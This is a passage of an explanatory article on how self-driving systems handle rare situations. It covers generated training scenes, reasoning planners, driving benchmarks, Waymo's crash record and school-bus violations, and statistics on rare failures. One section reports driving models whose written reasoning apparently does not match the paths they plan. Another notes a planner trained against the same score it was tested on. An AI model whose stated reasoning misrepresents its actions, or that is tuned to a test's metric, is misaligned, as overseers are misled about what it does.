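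A developer could run a better experiment simply by training three copies of a planner, one on daytime driveway clips alone, one with 1,000 generated night clips added, and one with 1,000 real night clips added instead. Testing all three on real driveways at night would show how much of the benefit of real data the generated clips provide.

### How many gaps recombination can fill

Even an imperfect generator could be very useful, because most missing combinations consist of familiar parts. In the earlier illustration, 5,000 clips of cars leaving driveways covered 886 of 2,400 combinations, or 37%. Suppose a generator can show each clip in any of the four kinds of light and five kinds of weather. The recordings then need to cover only the 120 combinations of vehicle, driveway slope and how much of the vehicle is hidden. Under the same assumptions, the 5,000 clips contain about 102 of these.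 Generating all 20 versions of each raises coverage to about 2,045 of the 2,400 combinations, or 85%. A generator that could also swap the vehicle would raise it to 100%.

These percentages count a clip as covering a combination even if the clip depicts it incorrectly. A generator is most likely to make mistakes where conditions interact, because it has the fewest real examples there. NVIDIA's 8,192 hours of driving may include only about three hours on residential streets at night with snow on the ground. A generator trained on such data would have few examples of how reversing lamps light up a snowbank. It might correctly combine what it has learned about lamps and snow, but engineers would need real recordings to check.

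Movement can be harder to generate correctly than appearance. Most videos of boat trailers show them going forwards, so a video generator may make a reversing trailer swing the wrong way, and a planner trained on the result would learn the same mistake. An ordinary physics simulator can calculate the trailer's movement from its length and the position of the hitch. A developer could then give the calculated positions to a video generator that accepts them, as GAIA-2 does, and use it only to produce the images.

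Someone also has to think of the scene to generate. Random variation is unlikely to produce an empty car rolling down a driveway, since parked cars in the generator's training videos nearly always stay still. Genario reduces the need for foresight by starting from failures, but each failure has to happen first. Mobileye accepts that developers can't realistically train against "black swan" events, which it describes as essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions.

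### How a vision-language-action model drives

A model with general knowledge might cope with an event that nobody listed as a training scenario. One such model is the vision-language-action model, a vision-language model that can also output a driving path. It splits the camera images into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, as it does with words. It also receives the car's recent motion and usually an instruction such as "go straight".

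If a pickup is backing a boat out of a driveway, the model might first describe the scene as "pickup reversing from the right, towing a boat", then infer that the trailer will enter the lane before the pickup does and plan to slow down gently. It finally produces a path for the car over the next few seconds. Some models write the path's coordinates as text. Others pass their internal values to a smaller network, which starts from a random path and removes the noise in steps, as a video generator does with a clip.

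*UniUGP* combines this approach with video generation. One part of the model describes and reasons about the driving scene, another plans the car's path, and a third predicts the video the cameras will record if the car follows that path. Predicting video lets the model learn from driving footage that has no written descriptions. The developer can turn off the video part in the car to save computing power.

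General-purpose models could help with rare situations because they learn from the internet, which contains far more variety than any fleet's recordings. Writing for Motional, Kannan (2026) argues in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that nobody can devise a protocol for every rare case, so a driving model has to reason through unfamiliar situations as a person would. But the model's general knowledge helps only if it changes the car's path. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* also warns that further training on driving data can erode that knowledge.

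### WOD-E2E and its Rater Feedback Score

WOD-E2E tests planners on 1,505 real driving segments of difficult situations. It scores each planned path against human judgements, because the recorded driver's path is often only one of several good ones. For each segment, a Waymo model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. Software picks a varied handful, and human raters choose three of these, including at least one good path, and score them. Each of the three starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

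The Rater Feedback Score measures how close the planner's path comes to each rated path, three and five seconds ahead:

score = r × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

Here r is the raters' score for a path, and e is the planner's distance from that path divided by the distance allowed, either along the road or sideways, whichever ratio is larger. For a car travelling at 40 km/h, the allowance is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 metres and 1.8 metres at five seconds. Within the allowance, the planner gets the full r, and beyond it the score falls quickly. The planner's final score is its best from any of the three paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

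This is a better measure than distance from a single recorded path, but the allowances are large for a driveway. Suppose the raters give 10 to a path on which the car brakes at 4 m/s² after half a second and stops in 21 metres. If a planner brakes at 2.75 m/s² instead, the car stops in 28 metres. It is 3.9 metres ahead of the rated path after three seconds and 7 metres ahead after five, so the planner also scores 10. If the hatchback is backing across the lane 24 metres ahead, a car on the rated path stops short of it, but a car on the planner's path hits it. Even if the raters had given a low mark to a path like the planner's, the planner would still score 10, because only the best match counts.

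Xu and colleagues describe six entries from 2025 in detail.

| Planner | Type | Training data besides WOD-E2E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Vision-language | CoVLA | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion | nuPlan | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language | None | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | CARLA, NAVSIM, WOD-Perception | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language | nuPlan, nuScenes | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | None listed | 7.543 |

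Poutine, a vision-language model, came first, but its lead was modest. The two diffusion planners, which generate a path from noise without a language model, beat AutoVLA. Swin-Trajectory, which uses three front cameras and a simple network, scored within half a point of Poutine.

Poutine's lead may also come partly from its reinforcement learning, which used the Rater Feedback Score, the same score it was tested on, as the reward. AutoVLA was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path. Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps vision-language models benefit from extra datasets. The final scores don't clearly show this, since HMVLM trained only on WOD-E2E and beat AutoVLA, which trained on two more datasets.

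### Models that don't act on their reasoning

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* introduces the KITScenes LongTail dataset to test whether a model's written reasoning agrees with the path it plans, as it should if the reasoning guides the path. The dataset has a thousand scenarios from Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, including road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 km/h. The paper used 400 of them to test models that had not trained on the dataset.

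Software extracts four actions from each model's reasoning, namely the intended steering and speed change for the first three seconds and for the last two. It then compares them with the same four actions worked out from the planned path. Each path also gets a score from 0 to 10 based on a comparison with reference paths. A path like the expert driver's gets 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed gets 7, and a reasonable path that doesn't follow the instruction gets 4. A path that resembles none of the references usually gets 3.5, going off the road gets 1, and a crash gets 0. Jerky or winding driving lowers the score by up to two points.

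The team then used a simple formula for how a car moves to convert the stated actions directly into a path, and scored that path too. The table shows eight of the ten models.

| Model | Made for | All four actions agree | Score of the model's path | Score of its stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Robotics | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| OneVL | Driving | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General use | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
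| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General use | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| AutoVLA | Driving | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Molmo2-ER | Robotics | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Requiring all four actions to agree is a strict test. When each action was checked separately, 50% to 77% of the stated actions matched the path, depending on the model. That is still poor for a system whose explanations are supposed to show why it drives as it does.

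For eight of the ten models, the stated actions, once converted into a path, scored higher than the path the model planned itself. The paper concludes that these models reason well but are bad at converting their reasoning into paths. This may be partly right, but some of the improvement may come from the conversion formula, which the team had tuned on human driving from the same dataset. The models had never seen that dataset. The conversion also limits how high a model can score, since even the expert driver's own actions scored only 5.93 after it.

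Removing the reasoning altogether raised Alpamayo 2's score slightly, from 5.06 to 5.10, and AutoVLA's from 3.13 to 3.30, but lowered OneVL's from 3.91 to 3.85. When the team made the two Alpamayo models' reasoning nonsensical, their paths got only moderately worse. A model's reasoning might therefore predict that the boat will swing into its lane, yet the model might plan almost the same path as it would without that reasoning.

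The paper also reports that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes than conventional planners. Alpamayo 2 clearly outperformed the best conventional planner, which scored 3.52. But AutoVLA scored lower than two of the three conventional models, so reasoning alone isn't enough. Alpamayo 2 does just as well without its written reasoning, so its advantage probably comes from something else, such as its size or training data. Alpamayo 2's median score was 3.5, which suggests that its typical path matched none of the references.

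The general-purpose models were at a disadvantage. They received a record of the self-driving car's own past motion but only a single image from its front camera, which can't show whether other cars are moving. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also cheaper, faster models, and their makers offer stronger ones.

### Reasoning as a training signal

Written reasoning may be more useful during training than on the road. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20,000 clips of rare or difficult driving, about 105 hours in total. Motional selected the clips from 10,000 hours of human driving, according to Kannan. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated candidate clips for difficulty from 1 to 10, and people checked every clip that scored at least 5 and confirmed 82% of them.

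A clip qualified only if something unusual made the recording car change what it was doing. The listed examples include a vehicle "reversing into traffic", so a car backing out of a driveway would count if the recording car's driver braked for it. A clip in which that driver should have braked but didn't would probably be left out, though it might be just as instructive.

The clips have three kinds of written annotation. Spatial annotations give the positions and movements of other road users. Decision annotations give the driver's action and the reason for it, and counterfactual annotations rate other possible actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Huang and colleagues trained several versions of one model, nuVLA, on the same clips with different annotations. They scored its five-second paths with a formula:

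score = collisions × road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human)

Each part of the score is higher for better driving. The scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road multiply the rest, so a path that does very badly on either gets little or no credit for comfort or progress.

The version trained only to plan paths scored 64.98 out of 100. Adding all three kinds of annotation raised the score to 73.09 and reduced the average distance from the human path to 1.56 metres, from 1.94. None of these versions wrote out reasoning while driving. A separate version that wrote out its reasoning scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for the equivalent version that didn't, and took 1.7 seconds per path instead of 0.2. At 40 km/h, a car covers 19 metres in 1.7 seconds, which is almost the distance it needs to brake firmly to a stop.

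This is the clearest evidence that reasoning annotations help, because the versions differed only in what they learned from the same clips. But much of the improvement may not come from reasoning. Spatial annotations alone, which mainly describe where things are and how they are moving, raised the score to 70.64, about 70% of the total gain. The test was also open-loop, and half of the bracketed part of the score rewards similarity to the human driver.

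Gemini wrote the first drafts of the explanations knowing what the driver did next, and it was instructed to interpret the scene so that the driver's path made sense. If a driver failed to slow for a reversing pickup, Gemini would have had to justify that. Human reviewers corrected the drafts, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight bias may remain.

Their experiments also show that a model with general knowledge can still be poor at estimating measurements in a scene. Before any training on the dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69% of multiple-choice questions about the geometry of a scene correctly, but only 3.9% of its numerical answers were close enough to count as correct. It might easily recognise a pickup with a boat trailer but misjudge how far away it is. Training improved an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 2.8% to 37.1% on the numerical questions. Even then, none of its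 five-second predictions of another road user's path had an average error of a metre or less.

The training also did not carry over fully to other data. The version trained with all three kinds of annotation scored 72.73 on NAVSIM, while a version trained on NAVSIM itself scored 81.95. Different sensors and scoring may explain part of the gap. Motional planned to run a public challenge on nuReasoning from September to December 2026, which should show whether other designs do better.

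### Which gaps each approach reduces

Generated scenes should help most with a common event in rare conditions, such as a dark hatchback backing out in heavy rain at dusk. The movement comes from a real clip, so the generator only has to change the appearance, and developers can check the result against the real rainy clips they have. General knowledge helps less here, because knowing what a reversing lamp is won't restore one that rain has blurred out of the image.

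Both approaches could help with a rare event that engineers can name, such as the pickup with the boat. A general-purpose model has probably learned what boat trailers look like, so it may need fewer examples to recognise one, but it is much less likely to predict the trailer's path accurately. Simulated examples can teach that movement if a physics simulator calculates it, and a few staged runs on a test track would show whether the simulation is accurate.

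Generated scenes do little to prepare a planner for an event that nobody has thought to describe, but general knowledge might help. A vision-language-action model's training text may include accounts of failed handbrakes, which could in principle help the model connect an empty car that has begun to roll with the need to stop. None of the three datasets tests this directly, because people or Gemini had already picked out their scenes as unusual, and most models in the WOD-E2E and nuReasoning tests had trained on other scenes of the same kinds. Huang and colleagues could use their data for a fairer test by removing one kind of event from training entirely, such as animals on the road, and comparing a planner built on a general-purpose model with one trained only on driving.

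## What deployed robotaxis and driver-assistance systems show

Robotaxis encounter situations that nobody chose in advance, so their record in traffic can reveal failures that a curated dataset would miss. Waymo has the longest public record. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) estimates that its fleet had 444 cars in May 2024. By October 2025 it had about 2,000, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week and had passed 100 million total miles in July 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars that can drive with nobody at the wheel, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000.

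### Waymo's crash rate and human drivers' crash rate

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile.

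The hard part was deciding what to count. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers in the United States don't report more than half of their crashes to the police. The team dealt with this in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 reports from all robotaxi companies to 977 incidents.
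2. They left out incidents that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred with the automation off, along with two that had no usable description. This left 736.
3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 incidents.
4. They took the 64 of these that involved a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel and divided by the 50 million miles such cars had driven. That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

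The result depends heavily on the third step, in which the researchers rejected 308 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in the sample. Counting all 372 would have made Waymo's rate nearly twice the human rate. But for the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have had to wrongly reject about 139 of the 308, which seems unlikely. Across all companies, the reports mention police involvement in only 16% of rejected incidents. If the same share of Waymo's rejected incidents were added back, its rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

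Adjusting for the mix of cities makes almost no difference to Waymo's overall result. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where people crash almost twice as often as in San Francisco, and this could have made Waymo look safer than it is. But at each city's human rate, people driving Waymo's miles would have had about 192 crashes, and Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

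The mix of streets within each city might make more of a difference. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's cars spent more time on slow streets, but nobody has published the mileage needed to adjust for it. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than human drivers', partly because about half of its crashed cars were empty. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car that does better than average isn't necessarily safe.

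Waymo's own figures are more favorable. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo's researchers account for under-reporting differently, in some comparisons by adding an estimate of the crashes that people don't report, and in others by counting only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag. One of these studies, from 2024, found a crash rate 55% lower than that of human drivers. The methods have different weaknesses but all find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, so that finding is probably right. They all depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies don't publish theirs, which makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash,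 according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The evidence gets much thinner for any single type of crash.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Running into the car ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Side or angled collision | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
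| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |
| Involving a reversing vehicle | 1 | 62% lower | 95% lower to 169% higher |

Fifty million miles of driving are enough to establish that Waymo's cars rarely run into the car ahead. It's still unclear whether they handle reversing vehicles better or worse than people do, because most of those collisions were too minor to count. The study covers driving only through December 2024, so it describes older software and doesn't include the failures that regulators investigated in 2025 and 2026.

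### Waymo and Austin's school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on and off. In Texas, drivers who approach a bus displaying these signals must stop and stay stopped. The Austin Independent School District put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras gave people outside Waymo a record of how its cars behaved in this one narrow scenario. Outsiders almost never have such a record for a scenario like a car leaving a driveway.

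Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software change sometimes caused its cars to drive on when they were stopping for a school bus. The software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way.

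By this account, the cars detected the bus and began to yield, so perception wasn't at fault. The new prediction method was wrong about the situation, and the planner then prioritized clearing the way over waiting. Thousands more pictures of school buses would have done little to fix this. The problem was also a regression, since Waymo says it didn't appear before the August release. A fixed set of simulated school-bus scenes might have caught it, but only if they ran long enough for the car to stop, wait and then proceed.

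One of the first violations to become public happened in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped bus, paused, then drove across the front of the bus and down its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency considered similar earlier incidents highly likely, given how many miles Waymo was driving.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

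### Violations after the fix

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had written on 5 November that the updates were in place, though some of those cars may not have received the new software yet because the rollout took 12 days. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo declined.

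The slow rollout can't explain a violation on 1 December, two weeks after the last car had received the fix. The district's police chief told FOX Business that students were boarding the bus and its red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo car passed (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*).

The next day Waymo decided to recall 3,067 cars, and it filed the recall on 10 December. All the cars already had the November software, so the filing documented the defect and the fix without changing how any car drove.

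Waymo also collected more data in early December, when the district lent it a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, described the session to School Transportation News. Waymo confirmed it in a statement to FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that mentions "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions".

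This was a small version of the staging that developers do on test tracks. At five minutes a run, four hours is enough for 48 runs, or about seven for each bus, with little change in the weather. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed, but Waymo was still reviewing the data in January and may not have trained on it by then, so the violations don't show that the data was useless. The recall report lists prediction and planning as the cause, but Waymo was recording the buses' light patterns. Reading those lights is a perception task, so the engineers may have suspected a second cause.

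On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car passed a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had been the first vehicle to stop for the bus, in clear, dry daylight. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Four human drivers had already passed the bus while the Waymo car waited, and a fifth passed after it.

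The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, but its preliminary account describes a different fault from the one Waymo fixed in November, in which the software classified the car as being in the way. This time the car stopped correctly and sent the right question to a remote assistant, then acted on the assistant's wrong answer. This failure could happen even if the driving network were perfectly trained on school buses, because the mistake came from a person outside the network. NHTSA had already asked how Waymo's remote assistants decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus. This was the first question in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December.

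There may also have been other causes before the August release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any happened before the release reached the cars, the change in prediction can't explain them.

### Whether the fix worked

By the middle of January, Austin had counted 24 violations. The first 19 came in about three months of school, or roughly 1.5 a week. The next five came in eight weeks, about three of them holidays, or around one per school week. The November fix may have helped, but these numbers are too small to be sure, and the amount of driving Waymo did near buses may have changed.

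Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it had opened a formal review of 2,895 cars to determine whether the recall had solved the problem. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA explained that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The Austin counts up to January suggest the opposite, with 19 of the 24 incidents recorded by 20 November, so NHTSA must be using a different or longer list.

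Waymo responded that it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That period includes several months of school, even allowing for the summer holidays, and is the best evidence that Waymo's later changes worked. It isn't proof, because a citation usually requires a camera or a police officer, and not every district has cameras on all its buses.

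Waymo also says that it handles school buses better than human drivers do. Human drivers often pass stopped buses illegally. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 cases a year, compared with 10,000–12,000 before the district began using them to issue citations. If about half of the 7,000 fell in the first five months of the school year, Waymo's 24 were about 0.7% of the total for that period. Waymo's cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses, which seems a high share for a company with about 3,000 cars spread over several cities.

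Peña told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the number were 3,000, 1.5 violations a week would be one in 2,000. But that rate divides violations in one city by encounters across the country, and "encounters" may include moving buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for the most useful figure, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

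### Floods, closed roads and a child near a school

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo's report to NHTSA gives no underlying cause, but the description suggests a planning fault, because the car had detected the water. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before this incident.

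Waymo responded by narrowing the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it began keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent fix. Such a restriction works immediately and requires no training examples. Austin's schools had asked for the same kind of restriction at school opening and closing times, but Waymo had refused. Passenger demand probably explains much of the difference, since many people want a taxi at those times and few need a fast road that might be flooded.

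In June 2026, Waymo recalled its software again because cars could enter a closed construction zone on a motorway and keep driving at speed, and it restricted motorway driving in the meantime. NHTSA says a planned update will "detect when the vehicle is in" such a zone and avoid entering one. That wording suggests the problem is at least partly one of perception, but it doesn't establish whether the cars failed to recognise the cones and signs or recognised them and drove on. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, says California barred Waymo from the state's motorways in November over these incidents. The Reuters reports on Waymo from the same week don't mention a ban, so this needs confirmation.

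During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic because the traffic lights were out, according to Lung and Carlson (2026) in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*. Drivers have a known rule for a single dead traffic light, but hundreds failing at once is closer to a situation missing from a scenario list. Waiting or requesting help can work for one car at one junction, but it can bring a district to a halt when every other car does the same.

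The most serious of these incidents for a person outside the car happened in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and ran across the road between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) doesn't assign a cause. Waymo told Blad that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

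That may well be true, but the comparison seems to take the approach speed as given, when a planner could have chosen a lower one. The hedge beside a driveway poses the same problem. With a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs 11 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 5 metres from 10 mph. The limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off time, which is a question about planning rather than reaction time.

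A list of incidents can reveal little about their causes. In an older investigation, opened in May 2024, NHTSA looked into 22 incidents in which Waymo cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles or appeared to ignore traffic signals and signs. A car that hits a chain may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and treated it as harmless. In the opening document, NHTSA covered both detection and response but didn't attribute the incidents to either.

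NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond properly, which is a practical case of the out-of-distribution problem. Tesla requires a human driver to watch the road, but glare and fog can blind the driver too. Because a human supervises the system, its crash rate measures the car and driver together, and a low rate might reflect alert drivers who took over in time.

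### Arguments about "edge cases"

Developers often call failures like these edge cases, but NHTSA stated in July 2026 that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. They disagree partly about what "rare" means.

A single car seldom encounters a burning building or a road full of fire hoses, but at two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would encounter a situation that occurs once every million miles about twice a week. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, roughly the average for Waymo's cars in 2025, would encounter it about 20 times a week. A developer with a fleet this large can therefore expect its cars to encounter such scenes, even if they are rare in its training data.

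Engineers could also have foreseen some rare situations, though not others, such as an empty car rolling down a drive. Fireworks and crowds fill American streets every 4 July. Every large fire produces smoke, which led Zoox to recall its software in 2026. Any city's emergency plans cover floods, roadworks and power cuts.

Koopman defines an edge case by its rarity in the training data, so a developer that calls a fire scene an edge case is only admitting to a gap in that data. NHTSA could accept that description and still expect the developer to fill the gap.

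School buses don't fit even this definition very well. If Waymo's cars met 3,000 a week over two million miles, they met one about every 670 miles, which is about as often as some of the more common situations in the long-tail illustration at the start. Waymo had plenty of recordings of buses. It apparently lacked a test for how a new way of predicting intentions interacted with an older tendency to keep out of the way, a gap that counting examples of school buses could not have revealed.

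The developers' argument still has some merit, because each software release creates new interactions of this kind and no list of tests will catch them all. A regulator that treated every one as negligence would discourage companies from changing their software, even to make it safer. It seems fairer to judge companies on how soon they notice a failure and whether the fix holds. Waymo did well on speed, starting the rollout about six weeks after the first known event, but badly on whether the fix held.

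### Why a low crash rate can hide a repeated failure

None of the school-bus violations involved a collision, so they had no effect on Waymo's crash rate. A few collisions would barely have changed it. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and crashes at the rate IIHS found for Waymo. It would have 128 crashes, compared with 406 for human drivers over the same distance. If its cars also passed a stopped school bus 1.5 times a week for 36 weeks of school, and hit a student in one case out of 50, that would add about one crash a year. The fleet's rate would rise from 1.28 to 1.29 crashes per million miles, still 68% lower than the rate for human drivers.

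Like the average error in training, the crash rate barely reflects rare failures. It is a sound way to judge whether a city would have fewer crashes if Waymo's cars replaced an equal number of human drivers, but not whether the cars will stop outside a school. It also can't be used to tell whether a fix has worked, because ending the violations altogether would leave the rate almost unchanged.

The crash rate also reflects the performance of past software. Waymo's cars had already driven more than 100 million miles when a release in August 2025 introduced the bus fault. Some of the good record from earlier versions carries over to a new one, but not necessarily in a scenario that the new version handles worse.

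Robotaxi failures differ from human ones mainly in that the same failure repeats across the fleet. Many different drivers made the 7,000 or so illegal passes in Austin because they were impatient, distracted or unsure of the law. Hafezizadeh credits the fall in violations partly to fewer repeat offenders, so people who receive a citation apparently tend to learn from it. Waymo's cars run essentially the same software, so the 24 violations they had been caught committing by January are more like repeat offenses by one driver. A fault in that software can appear wherever a car meets a school bus, including in several cities on the same morning.

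The shared software also lets Waymo correct every car within two weeks, which no school district can do with its human drivers. But a correction fixes only the fault engineers have identified. The whole fleet had been running the corrected software for eight weeks when the car on East Oltorf Street drove past the bus on 12 January.

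## Showing that a system is reliable in situations it has rarely met

Engineers can calculate how much a clean safety record proves, and for rare situations it is usually very little. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has met a pickup backing a boat out of a driveway 30 times and has handled it safely every time. A fleet that fails in one such encounter out of 20, on average, would still have a 21% chance of a clean record.

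### What a clean record proves

If a car fails in a fraction p of its encounters with a situation, the probability of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 30 clean encounters the bound is about 10%, so the record rules out only higher failure rates. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean encounters. If the situation occurs once in 100,000 miles, that means driving 3 billion miles, or 29 years at two million miles a week. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would need just under three years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would then need about 47,000 encounters to support the same claim.

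The table applies the formula to 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo's cars have driven with nobody at the wheel.

*Illustration only: the frequencies are invented.*

| Situation | How often a car meets it | Encounters in 200 million miles | Upper bound if there are no failures | Miles needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car backs out of a driveway | Once in 100 miles | 2 million | 1 in 670,000 | 3 million |
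| A pickup backs a boat out | Once in 100,000 miles | 2,000 | 1 in 670 | 3 billion |
| A pickup backs a boat out on snow | Once in 10 million miles | 20 | 1 in 7 | 300 billion |

A limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters is reasonable even for something as rare as the boat, because there are many rare situations. At that rate, a car would fail with the boat only once in a billion miles. But in the long-tail illustration at the start, a car meets one of the 90,000 rarest types about every four miles, so it would fail in one of those encounters every 43,000 miles.

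Developers can reduce the mileage they need by counting encounters with all the rare types together. In the same illustration, a fleet would collect 30,000 of them in about 130,000 miles. If the car handled them all without failing, that would show that its average failure rate across rare types is below 1 in 10,000, but not that it can handle any particular type. If the boat made up one in 30,000 of these encounters and the car always failed with it, there would still be a 37% chance that the fleet hadn't met the boat yet.

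The formula assumes that encounters are independent. Thirty encounters with the same pickup on the same driveway are closer to one independent encounter than to 30. If 30,000 encounters came in groups of ten so alike that a car would handle either all ten or none, they would count as 3,000, and the bound would rise to 1 in 1,000. Events that affect a whole city also break the assumption. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida quotes Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, on a power failure that puts out all the traffic lights. If 98% of a company's 1,000 cars cope, the other 20 are in trouble at the same time.

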